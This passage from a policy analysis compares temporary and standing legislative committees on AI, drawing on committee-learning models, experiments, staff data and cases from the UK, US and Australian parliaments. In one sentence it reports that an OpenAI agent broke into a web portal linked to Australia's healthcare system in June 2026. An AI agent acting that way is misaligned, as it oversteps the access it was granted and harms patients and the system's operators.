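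In this calculation, the value of learning depends on the number of decisions a committee makes, which its lifespan predicts poorly. A standing committee that takes up one AI bill in six years has no more reason to learn than a temporary committee with one bill. A temporary committee that handles three AI bills in its single year, before much of its knowledge has faded, values learning at up to 0.1575. This is the best theoretical argument for a short-lived committee, but it holds only if the committee has real decisions to make.

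A one-year committee would also specialise at a cost of 0.08 if it had a closed rule, which would raise the highest cost it would accept to 0.088. Without a closed rule, it would specialise if the cost fell below 0.0525. Money cannot lengthen a committee's life, but spending it on staff who already know the field lowers the cost of learning, which strengthens the committee's incentive to specialise.

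Nobody has measured k for any real committee, and the numbers have no natural unit. They are useful for comparing one arrangement with another, but 0.0525 is not an estimate of any real quantity.

### Students in the committee's seat

Records of real legislatures seldom show what members privately knew, so it is hard to tell from them whether a committee shared its knowledge honestly. In *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem by testing the theory in a game played by 320 undergraduates at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

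In each of 30 rounds, a computer drew a number between 0 and 100 and showed it to the students playing committee members. They sent messages to a student playing the chamber, who then chose a number and earned most by matching the computer's. The committee players earned most when the choice differed from the computer's number by a fixed amount, 10 in some sessions and 20 in others. Some groups had one committee member, and others had two with opposite biases, as in the version of the theory that Gilligan and Krehbiel published in 1989. The two-member groups played under either an open or a closed rule.

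The table gives the chamber player's average loss, which is the squared distance between the player's choice and the number. Someone who ignored every message and always chose 50 would lose about 833 on average. The predictions come from Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibria. The 308 for one member is the 0.0308 worked out above, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Arrangement | Bias 10: predicted | Bias 10: observed | Bias 20: predicted | Bias 20: observed |
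|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member, open rule | 308 | 134 | 608 | 383 |
| Two members, open rule | 53 | 94 | 427 | 307 |
| Two members, closed rule | 73 | 131 | 187 | 368 |

Biased members did pass on useful information, and with a single member the chamber players did much better than theory predicted. Earlier experiments with one informed player had found the same. People shared more of what they knew than a strategic committee would, and others acted on it. Losses also rose with bias in every arrangement. Krishna and Morgan had shown that under an open rule two opposed members could in principle lead the chamber to the exact truth at either level of bias, but the students came nowhere near this.

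The closed rule did not produce significantly better information than the open rule, but it let the proposing member pull outcomes toward their own preference. The chamber players therefore did better overall under the open rule, which let them choose freely.

A second informed member did not help significantly either, which surprised the researchers. When two messages conflicted, some chamber players ignored both and chose 50, which Battaglini and colleagues call the confusion effect. The effect was statistically significant only at the larger bias. Each arrangement had only four independent groups, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the second member. Even so, this result complicates the advice that a committee on AI should let its members hear experts disagree. Hearing a disagreement does not help much if nobody can judge it, and members may respond by doing nothing.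 In a separate experiment by three of the same researchers, two informed players did help when the question had more than one dimension, as most questions about AI do.

The students playing committee members were given the number without having to work for it. The experiment therefore bears on whether a chamber can use what its committee knows, but it does not test whether members will put in the effort to gain that knowledge, which is the choice that matters most for a temporary committee. The game also reshuffled the groups each round, so no chamber player could learn whom to trust. Legislators who have worked together for years are better placed to judge this, but members of a new committee may not be.

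### Knowledge that fits only one bill

In the equation x = p + ω, the same ω applies to every policy, so anyone who knows how one policy will turn out can calculate how every other would. Hirsch and Shotts think this suits some questions, such as how large a stimulus a recession calls for, but misses much of what committees learn. During the US health reform of 2009, a bipartisan group in the Senate Finance Committee worked out Medicare savings that could have helped pay for a liberal, moderate or even conservative reform. The Senate health committee, by contrast, learned how to design a workable public insurance plan, which was useful only to someone who wanted a public plan.

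In their own model, a committee has no private information. It spends effort to improve the quality of a bill, which everyone can see and values whatever their politics. If the knowledge behind that quality is transferable, the chamber can amend the bill to the position it prefers and keep the quality, but if the knowledge is specific to one policy, moving the bill destroys the quality.

When knowledge is transferable, Hirsch and Shotts get the same result as Gilligan and Krehbiel. Closed rules encourage learning, because under an open rule the chamber can use the committee's work for its own ends. When knowledge is policy-specific, an open rule produces more learning. A committee without procedural protection can still get some of its way by writing a bill good enough that the chamber prefers not to amend it. Under a closed rule the committee already has influence, so it gains less from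 the extra work.

Their formulas give simple numbers in an example where the chamber's ideal policy is 0, the committee's is 1 and the status quo is 0.5, with losses squared as before. The committee's effort adds a random amount of quality, drawn from an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so small gains are common and large ones are rare.

| Kind of knowledge | Highest cost under an open rule | Highest cost under a closed rule |
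|---|---|---|
| Transferable | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| Policy-specific | 1.56 | 1.10 |

In the case that produces 1.56, the committee aims its bill at 0.5, halfway between the two ideals. The chamber could move the bill to 0, but it would lose the quality, so it passes the bill unamended whenever the quality is worth more than 0.25 to it. It does so about 78% of the time.

Knowing how well current models can hack is transferable expertise, because it is equally useful to members who want light rules and members who want strict ones. Knowing how to write a workable rule that companies must give outside testers the version of a model they will release is policy-specific, because it is useful mainly for that policy. By this reasoning, a temporary committee with a definite bill to write has more reason to learn than one that surveys the opportunities and risks of AI. It may not need special protection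 from amendments, but it does need a way to get the bill to a vote.

### Who gets a seat

Scholars disagree about what committees are for, and their theories lead to different guesses about who would sit on a temporary one. They developed these theories mainly to explain the permanent committees of the US Congress, so applying them to temporary committees is an extrapolation.

On the informational account, a chamber should choose committee members whose views are close to its own and who can learn the subject easily, ideally because they already follow it. Gilligan and Krehbiel found that the closer a committee's preferences are to the chamber's, the more likely it is to learn something the chamber can use. According to Hirsch and Shotts, however, when knowledge is policy-specific, the chamber may want members with unusually strong views, because they care enough about moving policy to do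 the work. A biased committee can also be the chamber's best choice in models that add a lobbyist, such as the one in *Legislative Committees as Information Intermediaries*.

The distributive theory, associated with Barry Weingast and others, holds that committees exist to share out benefits. Members trade support across subjects, and a seat on a powerful committee assures each member that the others will honour the trade. On this view, seats on an AI committee would go to members whose constituents have most at stake, such as those with large data centres or technology companies in their districts. But a seat that expires in a year gives little assurance, and a committee that cannot report bills has few benefits to distribute. Members seeking benefits for their districts would do better to stay on the standing committees. A temporary committee might therefore attract less interest overall,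 and fewer members with local interests in AI.

In Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins's partisan theory, committees are instruments of the majority party. Leaders give seats to loyal members to reward them and to control the agenda. This is easier with a new committee, because no sitting members have a claim to keep their places. Leaders would pick members they trust to follow the party line, and those members would learn what helps the party's case. The commission that House Democrats set up in 2025 fits this theory in that it has no Republicans, though several of its leading members had already worked on AI in the bipartisan task force.

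| Account | Likely members | What they would most want to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | Members near the middle of the chamber who already follow AI | How policies would turn out |
| Distributive | Members whose districts gain or lose most from AI | Effects on local jobs, power supply and investment |
| Partisan | Members whom party leaders trust | Facts that help the party's case |

A fourth account treats committees as extra hurdles that make it harder for outsiders to buy a law, and it gives little guidance on who should sit on them.

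Ambrus, Sándor and You (2012), in *Testing an informational theory of legislation*, used roll-call votes to test how well the informational account fits the US House. As the theory predicts, bills from sponsors with a strong slant tended to go to committees with a similar slant, and bills from moderate sponsors went to roughly unbiased committees. The further a sponsor was from the middle, the less likely the House was to protect the bill with a closed rule. But a great deal of variation remained, which Ambrus and colleagues took as a sign that other motives also shape committee appointments and the choice of rules. The distributive and partisan accounts could explain much of it. A chamber setting up an AI committee will probably have several motives too, and the membership list will be better evidence of the mixture than the accompanying speeches.

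### What the models leave out

The models treat a committee as one person, but each member of a real committee would rather someone else did the reading. The models therefore probably overstate how much any committee, temporary or standing, will learn. Standing committees have had longer to develop habits that counter this problem, such as giving each member a subject and deferring to that member on it. The models also leave out the possibility that a chair keeps information from colleagues.

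The models do not include staff. Legislators get much of their knowledge by hiring people who have their own careers to consider. A specialist may be glad to spend a year on a select committee and then move on, even when the members have little reason to learn. But a job that is certain to end could be harder to fill, particularly when AI companies are hiring the same people.

In the models, the chamber can consult only its committee. In practice it can also turn to government agencies. *Agenda Influence Under Information Asymmetry* (2026), a preprint on the US Congress, argues that agencies' influence over what Congress takes up depends on how their capacity compares with that of its committees, and varies with the maturity of the policy field. AI is a young field, and an agency such as AISI makes a committee's own learning less valuable, because the chamber would not be guessing blindly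 without the committee. It also makes that learning easier, because the committee can learn from the agency. The agency could therefore either increase or reduce how much the committee learns.

Both main models are also about writing laws. Overseeing a company involves no bill or amendment rule, so the worked figures cannot measure how much a committee gains by understanding a safety report well enough to question an executive about it. A member may gain most from a sharp public exchange, which they can prepare for quickly, and little from months of follow-up that nobody watches. That would give short-lived committees a stronger incentive to hold hearings than to check whether companies did what they promised.

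The one-year and six-year calculation also omits the value of knowledge after the temporary committee ends, which understates members' incentive to learn because they usually stay in the legislature. Someone who hopes to chair an AI subcommittee, or to be the colleague whom others consult about AI, can use the knowledge in decisions throughout their career and may learn as eagerly as a member of a standing committee. Party leaders can strengthen that motive by choosing members who already sit on the committees that will handle AI bills, where they could keep using what they learned.

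## What remains after a temporary committee ends

A legislature can retain a temporary committee's knowledge in its members, staff and records, and it loses knowledge from each in a different way. An ambitious member may spend years using what they learned on the committee, but the legislature benefits only if that member keeps their seat and colleagues know whom to ask.

| Store | What it keeps best | How the legislature loses it |
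|---|---|---|
| Members | Judgement about witnesses, the reasons behind past choices | Defeat, retirement, promotion, a move to another committee |
| Staff | How a company's documents fit together, which requests worked | The job ends, a company pays more, a manager reassigns them |
| Records | Exact words, dates and promises | Nobody reads them, or the contents go out of date |

A committee's knowledge is not lost as soon as the committee closes, but the people who hold it no longer meet, and nobody is responsible for combining it.

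### How much members learn by staying

The best-known measurements of what legislators gain from experience come from North Carolina, where the nonpartisan N.C. Center for Public Policy Research asked legislators, lobbyists and reporters every two years to rate each state legislator's effectiveness. *Legislative Effectiveness and Legislative Careers* (Padró i Miquel and Snyder, 2006) tracked the same legislators' ratings from term to term. Effectiveness rose sharply over the first few terms, even after the researchers adjusted for party and the positions members held, and it did not decline through nine terms. Part of the pattern could have come from weak legislators losing their seats or giving up, but Padró i Miquel and Snyder concluded that members also learned by doing the job.

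Legislators in North Carolina serve two-year terms, so the steep part of their learning curve lasts perhaps four to six years, compared with eight months for the Australian Senate's entire AI inquiry.

These ratings are opinions, and legislators may score well simply because they are familiar. *Legislative Effectiveness in the American States* (2020) offers a check by scoring legislators on how far their bills got, with more weight for important bills and later stages. It includes 80,344 scores from 97 state chambers between 1987 and 2018. Senior members, committee chairs and members of the majority party scored higher, and the scores correlated highly with the North Carolina ratings. Worsham and Coble (2017), in *In the Legislature, Second Term Republicans Gain in New Effectiveness Rankings*, listed similar influences on those ratings over the years, and added personal skill.

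Legislators take some of this skill with them to later jobs. According to *Effective State Legislator to Effective Congressional Representative* (2020), legislators who were highly effective in the more professional state legislatures did better in Congress than their less effective counterparts. Hansen and Treul (2024) found that first-term state legislators who had held an earlier office were, overall, no more effective than novices. But new state senators who had served in the state's lower house were more effective early in their senate careers. Experience seems to help most when the new job resembles the old one. If so, experience on a temporary AI committee would help a member a good deal on a standing committee that handles AI bills, and much less on one that handles farm subsidies.

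These findings apply only partly to investigative committees, because the scores were designed to measure success in passing laws, not oversight. Learning to get a bill past a hostile chair does not teach a legislator how to question an engineer. Questioning probably also improves with several years of practice, but the North Carolina curve cannot show how quickly.

### End dates and effort

What remains after a committee ends also depends on how much effort its members put into learning, which an end date may reduce. The cleanest evidence comes from Argentina, where a lottery gave some members of the House of Representatives longer terms than others. Dal Bó and Rossi's *Term Length and Political Performance* found that members with longer terms did more on several objective measures of legislative output, and a second lottery in the Argentine Senate gave similar evidence. Because the terms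 were assigned by lottery, the difference cannot come from better politicians winning longer terms. The result goes against the theory that frequent elections make politicians work harder, and fits the informational model's prediction that people invest less when they have less time to benefit. But a committee seat is only a small part of a politician's job, so a committee's end date probably affects effort less than the end of a term does.

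Sixteen US states limit how long legislators may serve. In their last permitted term, legislators sponsor fewer bills, do less committee work and miss more votes. Some of these states let members run again after a break, and there the drop is much larger among members who never do. Most members of a temporary AI committee resemble those who return, in that they have a career ahead of them, so the committee's end date should reduce their effort less than that of members about to retire.

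### Staff

Legislatures also keep knowledge by employing people who know policy, but the personal offices of US House members have devoted a shrinking share of their budgets to such staff. *Partisan Competition and the Decline in Legislative Capacity among Congressional Offices* (Crosson, Furnas and colleagues, 2021) uses 236,000 quarterly payroll records for about 120,000 people who worked in these offices, and classifies their roles using a staff directory. The median office spent 27.1% of its budget on staff with policy responsibilities in the 1995–96 Congress and 18.3% in the 2013–14 Congress.

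Both parties made the shift, and it came from members who stayed in office as well as from newcomers. Crosson and colleagues attribute it to power moving to party leaders. A member who has little say over major bills gains little from an expensive policy specialist, and one whose party may lose its majority at the next election has good reason to spend on publicity.

These figures describe personal offices, but committees did not make up the difference. After winning the House in 1994, Republicans cut a third of committee staff, and Congress abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on scientific questions. Crosson and colleagues report that the committee cuts have lasted and that, among types of committee staff, spending has risen overall only for communications staff. Furnas and LaPira report in *Congressional Brain Drain* that the share of members' staff working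 in Washington fell from more than 70% in the 1970s to about half in recent years. The rest work in home districts, mainly helping constituents.

It is hard to show that losing staff makes a legislator less effective, because budget cuts usually hit everyone at once, leaving no comparison group. *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* studies an exception. In 1995 the House abolished its "legislative service organizations", caucuses with staff of their own. The members who led them abruptly lost those staff while other members did not, and the article finds that the leaders became less effective lawmakers. The study covers a small group of members in one unusual year, and it again measures lawmaking rather than investigations. Even so, the evidence on staff carries over to investigations better than the evidence on members' tenure, because staff do much of the work of an investigation,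 from drafting requests to comparing the answers. Losing staff therefore hurts an investigating committee more than it hurts a lawmaker, who can still persuade colleagues without them.

A temporary committee's staff can change before it ends. Parliament of Australia's *Members* lists ten people as staff of the 2024 Senate committee, but only three appear to have served throughout. The Senate's permanent department employs such staff and moves them between inquiries, so Parliament kept their services when the committee closed but no longer had them as a team working on AI.

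### Westminster's disposable committees

The UK House of Commons has long given important work to temporary public bill committees, each set up for a single bill. PSA Parliaments, a group of academics who study legislatures, lists the committees' being temporary and non-specialist among the known weaknesses of law-making at Westminster, and notes that many other legislatures do things differently.

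The most detailed case for change is *Fitting the Bill*, a June 2013 report by Meg Russell, Bob Morris and Phil Larkin, published by the Constitution Unit at University College London. In many other parliaments, the committee that questions a government department also examines its bills, so members can apply what they learn in one task to the other. The Commons gives the two tasks to different groups of MPs. Russell (2014) reported in *The pressure is growing for Commons bill committee reform* that the Speaker, John Bercow, had called reform overdue and that his remarks closely matched the report's proposals.

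The think tank Reform proposed that permanent select committees should scrutinise bills instead of temporary bill committees. Thompson, in *While far from perfect, the work of bill committees*, replied that bill committees were less ineffective than Reform suggested and questioned whether select committees should be given more power. Ministers often respond to a point made in committee by changing the bill themselves at a later stage, so counting only the amendments that pass in committee understates the committee's influence.

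The evidence here mostly compares procedures and does not measure what members know. Parliaments also differ in other ways, including how tightly parties control their members. A bill committee works to a tight timetable on a text the government wrote, usually with a government majority. A temporary committee on AI picks its own witnesses and writes its own conclusions, so its members have more reason to learn. But the split between the people who investigate and the people who legislate does carry over to AI committees, because the members who write the law may not have heard any of the evidence.

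### Standing committees lose people too

Chamber rules keep a standing committee in existence but do not keep its members in place. Parliament of Australia's *Membership of Committee* lists the ten members of a continuing House committee chaired by Ed Husic, a former science minister. Two of the ten joined on 10 March 2026, in the middle of an inquiry, when two members left. All four belong to the Coalition, the alliance of the Liberal and National parties, so the change left the deputy chair as the only Coalition member who had been there from the start. One of those who left, Aaron Violi, went on working on the subject elsewhere in parliament. By August he was the opposition's spokesman on the digital economy, science and cyber security, according to the titles in *Joint Statement* (Hastie, Duniam and Violi, 2026).

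An election can remove far more experience at once. According to UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, a Commons inquiry into how to govern AI ran from October 2022 to 28 May 2024, just before a general election. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a permanent Commons committee, published another major report on AI, *Guardrails for growth*. Nine of its eleven members had entered Parliament at the July 2024 election. A tenth, Sarah Edwards, had won a by-election in October 2023, a year into the earlier inquiry. Only the chair, Liam Byrne, had been an MP throughout that inquiry.

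The new members still produced a detailed report identifying ten gaps in British rules, including no legal power to access companies' models and no independent checks on the companies' safety claims. This suggests that a committee can rebuild a good deal of expertise from advisers, witnesses and earlier papers in little more than two years, but also that a permanent committee may have a lot to rebuild.

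A chamber can also lose experience unevenly. The Associated Press (2016) counted sixteen North Carolina legislators who had resigned or were not coming back and whom a survey ranked in the top half of their chamber for effectiveness. They included the chair of the Senate's rules committee, ranked second among senators, and a co-chair of its finance committee.

The main advantage of a standing committee is that new members serve alongside experienced ones. Suppose it replaces a fifth of its members each year, at random. About half of the original members are left after three years (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), and about a quarter after six. But each year there are four returning members for every newcomer, and newcomers can ask them why the committee dropped an idea or stopped trusting a witness. A temporary committee has no successors to pass this knowledge on to, even if it keeps every member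 until its last day. If an election replaces nine of eleven members, a standing committee also loses most of this overlap, and then depends on its staff and files much as a new committee would.

### The House Task Force

Most members of the US House's bipartisan task force on AI stayed in Congress after it ended, but they had no further reason to meet as a group. The Speaker and the Democratic leader had each chosen twelve members in February 2024. The task force was assigned to write a report with principles and policy proposals, in consultation with the committees responsible, according to FedScoop's *House leaders announce new, bipartisan AI task force*. Some members brought knowledge with them. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, was studying machine learning as a graduate student. Three of the twelve Democrats already sat on the House science committee, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie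 Foushee's *Three Democratic Science Committee Members Tapped for Bipartisan AI Taskforce* (2024).

The leaders did not choose members with retention in mind. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, had announced three months before her appointment that she would retire at the end of 2024. She left as planned, and Michelle Steel, a California Republican, lost her seat in November 2024. The other 22 members, or 92%, returned in January 2025, a month after the group reported. That rate was far higher than the Commons rate after its 2024 election.

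No more than 21 task force members can be in the House when the new Congress meets in January 2027, because Haley Stevens of Michigan ran for the Senate instead. Other retirements and defeats in 2026 may have lowered the number further. Most members will probably still be there three years after the task force began, which is more than critics of temporary committees might expect.

Several members took their knowledge into standing committees. In January 2025 French Hill, an Arkansas Republican, became chair of the Financial Services Committee, and Jay Obernolte, who had led the task force, became chair of the science subcommittee that deals with research and technology. In March 2025 Obernolte and Beyer reintroduced the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give researchers access to computing power and data for AI. Eshoo, its lead sponsor in 2023, had since left Congress. The bill was older than the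 task force, and both men had backed the first version, so its reintroduction shows that colleagues can continue a departed member's project but is weak evidence of what they learned on the task force.

The Democratic commission of December 2025 is a closer test because its founders set out to build on the earlier task force. Eleven Democrats from the task force were still in the House, but of the five commission leaders that Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office named, only co-chairs Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee had served on it. The third co-chair, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, had not, and neither had Lofgren and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrats on the science and energy committees. Those three would therefore have had to catch up from the report, the staff, or Lieu and Foushee.

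Including Lofgren and Pallone may matter more than the continuity, because a party that wins the House normally makes its senior committee members chairs. If both take over in January, they could bring what the commission learned in 2026 directly to committees that can write bills and issue subpoenas. The Republicans who learned about AI in 2024 will still have that knowledge, but they will no longer be chairs.

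### The Lords committee and its follow-up

Members of the House of Lords are better placed to remember, because they do not face elections. The Lords set up a select committee on AI in June 2017, which ended after reporting in April 2018. The Liaison Committee, which oversees the work of the other committees, later returned to the subject. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Committee* describes this follow-up as a one-off evidence session on the earlier committee's recommendations. The Liaison Committee produced a second report, *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*, in December 2020, and the government replied to it.

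The follow-up made ministers account for recommendations they might otherwise have forgotten and put their answers on the record, but it could do little more. The session reviewed what the 2018 committee had asked for, although AI had advanced for more than two years since then. A single session left no time to check a minister's answer against what officials or companies were doing. Once the government had replied, the Liaison Committee had other subjects to deal with, and there was no AI committee to notice if ministers failed to do what they had said.

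Lord Holmes of Richmond, a former member of the 2017–18 committee, did more to keep the subject alive. He introduced a bill to regulate AI in November 2023 and again in March 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), a record of that day's proceedings, shows that he was still calling for a cross-sector AI bill eight years after the committee reported. Lord McNally, who spoke next, said that he and Holmes sat on the Lords Communications and Digital Committee and had benefited from its hearings on AI. The Lords reappoints that committee each session, so Holmes has been able to keep learning there. His bill had not become law by June 2026. Without the temporary committee, a former member can keep raising an issue but has few ways to make the government act on it.

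### Australia's two inquiries

Australia has had two temporary AI committees, and comparing them can show how much one passes on to the next. The Senate's committee reported in November 2024. Parliament created the joint select committee 21 months later, on 20 August 2026, and gave it until 30 November to report on 13 areas. *Stop the Stitch Up* (2026), a petition by the Australian campaign group GetUp, complained that the public had only 16 working days to submit evidence. With so little time, the new committee had good reason to start from its predecessor's work.

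Few people from the 2024 inquiry worked on the new one. Eight senators served on the 2024 committee at some point, one of them as a participating member. At least one of the eight, the independent senator David Pocock, took part in both inquiries. Neither the new committee's Labor chair, Jo Briskey, who entered parliament in 2025, nor its Liberal deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, had served on the old one. The new joint committee also included members of the House of Representatives, who could not have sat on the 2024 Senate committee. Any of the 2024 researchers who joined the new secretariat would have returned to AI after nearly two years on other subjects.

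Pocock's position shows how little one returning member can do. GetUp called Kate Chaney, a member of the lower house, the only independent on the committee, so Pocock may have been a participating member, who can question witnesses but not vote. He also has a lot of other work. His *Committee Work* says he has been a voting or participating member of 21 of the 35 Senate committees in this parliamentary term. He had followed the subject longer than any other member, and he disagreed most publicly with the report. He had written separate comments in 2024, and in 2026 he was further from the majority. CPA's *Pocock* (2026), an article in the newspaper of the Communist Party of Australia, reports that he wrote a 69-page dissent calling for, among other things, a 5% levy on data centres' revenue.

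The records of the 2024 inquiry were easy to access. Parliament of Australia's *Additional Documents* still holds witnesses' written answers, including several from CSIRO, the national science agency. Senators had asked CSIRO about an ethical framework for AI, technical standards and the technology behind large language models, and it replied in June 2024. An answer about ethical principles would still have been useful to the new committee, but one about the state of the technology would mostly have been two years out of date.

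Comparing the two committees' recommendations gives a rough test of whether anyone used the earlier findings. Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) opens by recommending a dedicated law, covering the whole economy, to regulate high-risk uses of AI. It also recommends that general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, count as high-risk by definition. By August 2026, according to Webb and colleagues, a single framework for the whole economy was no longer under consideration. The new committee concentrated on the companies instead. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee's early advice, sent to the prime minister in October, recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies. It also recommended giving the security agencies early access to new models as a condition of letting companies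 train them in Australia.

Much of that advice responded to a breach in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal linked to Australia's healthcare system. The public learned of it only in September, and the 2024 senators could not have known about it. There was more continuity on copyright, where both committees concluded that AI companies should pay for the Australian work they train on. But creators would have made the same case to any committee, so the agreement does not prove that the second committee had studied the first one's evidence.

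The politics had changed as well. In 2024 two Coalition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, warned in their *Dissenting report* against policies that would get in the way of AI's opportunities. Two years later the Coalition proposed the joint committee and Duniam helped to lead it. Reynolds had left the Senate by then. The two big parties agreed on far more the second time because of a change of position and public alarm, and shared experience on the earlier committee had little to do with it.

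The second committee also had trouble questioning witnesses, the task that depends most on practice. In early October, less than seven weeks after parliament created it, the committee questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, then wrote in *The Guardian* that it was "disappointing that the committee didn't lob a few harder questions" at Kwon. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) reports that when Walsh himself gave evidence two weeks later, Duniam, the deputy chair, demanded to know why he had not supplied the tough questions beforehand. The complaint was partly fair, because committees do rely on outsiders for help, but a committee with experienced staff would have asked Walsh for questions before Kwon appeared. Walsh's opinion alone is thin evidence about the quality of the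 hearing, though Duniam's reply did not dispute that harder questions were needed.

In March 2025, the Australian parliament's permanent committee for auditing government spending recommended a statutory joint committee on AI and emerging technologies. Its purpose would be "fully effective oversight" of how the government and public service manage AI, according to a parliamentary release carried by Medianet (2025). The audit committee's chair, Linda Burney, left parliament at the election two months later, and the recommendation had not led to a committee by August 2026, when parliament chose a temporary one. The temporary committee made a similar request in its October letter and again in its final report, which asked for a new committee dedicated to monitoring AI, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. If parliament agrees, the parties could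 appoint several of the 2026 members to the new committee and assign some of the same staff. If they don't, the new committee will have the transcripts but will have to learn the rest again.

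## Who controls the agenda on AI

Australia's joint committee could ask for a permanent successor, but it could not create one or make parliament vote on the idea. Agenda control consists of four powers, and a committee can have some without the others.

A committee can draw attention to an issue, for instance by questioning a chief executive on television. It can also choose what to investigate, receive bills and report them to the full chamber, and block bills by never taking them up. Blocking is easy to overlook because it happens without a vote. In the US House, a bill that its committee ignores normally dies unless 218 members, a majority, sign a petition to bring it to the floor.

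Temporary committees can usually draw attention and investigate, but they seldom receive bills and so have nothing to block.

| Committee | Draw attention | Choose what to investigate | Report bills | Block bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US House global warming committee (2007) | Yes | Yes, within energy and climate | No | No |
| European Parliament AI committee (2020) | Yes | Within a list of topics | No | No |
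| Australian Senate AI committee (2024) | Yes | Within a list of topics | No | No |
| US joint deficit committee (2011) | Yes | Only ways to cut the deficit | Yes, its own proposal | No |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Providing for the expenses of certain committees of the House of Representatives* (2007) created the global warming committee without legislative jurisdiction. Its "sole authority" was to investigate, study, make findings and develop recommendations. Otherwise it had the powers of a standing committee, which under House rules include issuing subpoenas. Membership did not count towards the limit on how many committees a member may join, so nobody had to give up a seat elsewhere. The committee had to close on 31 December 2008 and leave its records to standing committees chosen by the Speaker.

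The European Parliament's *Decision on setting up a special committee on artificial intelligence* gave the committee 33 members and 12 months. The committee was to analyse AI's effects on many sectors and submit an evaluation to the responsible standing committees.

A legislature can guarantee a vote on a temporary committee's proposal. In 2011 Congress required by law that both chambers vote on the deficit committee's proposal without amending it, but the committee's members failed to agree on one.

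### How committees gain and keep territory

Committees gain the right to receive bills on a subject partly by rule and partly by precedent. In *Turf Wars* (1997), the political scientist David King distinguished a committee's "statutory" jurisdiction, which the chamber's rules set out, from its "common law" jurisdiction, which builds up one bill at a time. When a bill fits no committee neatly, the House parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, decides which committee it mostly concerns, and later bills on the subject tend to go to the same committee. Ambitious members therefore draft bills so that the parliamentarian will send them to their own committees, and hold hearings to show that those committees already know the subject. King compared the major rewrites of the House's jurisdiction rules with earlier referrals and found that the rewrites mostly recorded jurisdiction that committees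 had already gained.

In *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress* (1995), Jeffery Talbert, Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner used decades of hearings on drug abuse, nuclear power, pesticides and smoking to study what hearings without a bill achieve. Committees used such hearings to claim subjects that belonged to rival committees, and the hearings could push a reluctant rival into acting. This is some of the best evidence that a committee can affect legislation it does not handle. But a select committee that is about to expire is much less of a threat to its rivals than a standing committee, which might one day take over their subjects.

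Baumgartner and Jones's *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) uses nuclear power as one of its main cases to explain why the choice of committee affects policy. For more than two decades the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy alone handled nuclear bills in Congress, and most of its members supported the industry. Opponents who failed there took their case to other committees, the courts and state regulators. Baumgartner and Jones counted hearings and press articles and recorded whether each was favourable or critical. As the coverage turned critical, more committees held hearings, and most of those were critical too. Congress abolished the joint committee in 1977. Their work suggests that a new committee can reopen debate on a subject that an established one has shielded from criticism, but also that a single committee with sole charge of AI could grow too close to the industry.

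In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), Cox and McCubbins argue that the majority party's main power in the House is to keep bills that would divide it from reaching a vote, and that committee chairs use this power on the party's behalf. Their evidence is how often a bill passes although most members of a party voted against it. Over more than a century of final votes, this happened to the majority party on only a few per cent of bills, and to the minority far more often. Krehbiel objected that some of this gap would appear even if parties had no power, because the members in the middle of the chamber usually belong to the majority. Whoever is right, a committee that never receives bills cannot block them.

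These accounts help explain why a new issue that cuts across committees tends to get a temporary committee. Several chairs already have some claim to the issue, and they have the influence to resist losing it to a new standing committee. In 1974 the House considered a plan from a committee under Richard Bolling to redraw committee jurisdictions. Members and interest groups who stood to lose from the plan fought it hard, and the House adopted a much weaker version. Chairs can accept a select committee with no authority over bills because it takes no jurisdiction from them, but that lack of authority also leaves it weak.

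### The House committee on global warming

Nancy Pelosi became Speaker in January 2007 and wanted action on climate change. The Energy and Commerce Committee handled most climate bills, and its chair, John Dingell of Michigan, had long defended the car industry. *Pelosi Announces the Creation of Select Committee on Energy Independence* (Speaker Nancy Pelosi's office, 2007) described a body that would draw attention to the issue and gather information, while Pelosi asked the committees with jurisdiction to act. Dingell objected to having a rival, and the committee that the House approved in March had no legislative authority.

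Representative Tom Cole, an Oklahoma Republican, complained that the House was funding the Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming, which he said had "no duties, no responsibilities, no legislative priorities" (The Washington Times, 2007). Its two-year budget was $3.7 million, about 18% of what Energy and Commerce received. The House renewed the committee for a second Congress, and it held 80 hearings and briefings between March 2007 and December 2010, according to GovInfo.

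The main test of its influence is the American Clean Energy and Security Act, which would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. The House passed it on 26 June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate never voted on it. Henry Waxman of California and Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote the bill. Markey chaired the global warming committee, but the two men wrote the bill and got it through in Energy and Commerce, where Markey also chaired the energy subcommittee and Waxman had become chair of the full committee that year.

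*House Report 111-709*, the final report of the U.S. House Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming, credits the committee with a "substantial role" in this and other bills. One way to check is to compare the bill with the principles the committee published in 2008, after its first two years of hearings. The committee called for an economy-wide cap-and-trade system, with emissions cuts of at least 20% by 2020 and at least 80% by 2050. The bill used cap and trade, with cuts of about 17% by 2020 and 83% by 2050. If both sets of figures use the same base year, the bill fell short of the committee's 2020 target and exceeded its 2050 target.

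The resemblance proves little, because other climate proposals of the time used the same approach. The committee's own list of such proposals included a Waxman bill and a draft that Dingell circulated in October 2008. The change in who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee probably mattered more. House Democrats voted 137 to 122 in November 2008 to replace Dingell with Waxman, and within eight months the House had passed a climate bill. The November general election had also brought in a sympathetic president and a larger Democratic majority, so Waxman's arrival was not the only cause.

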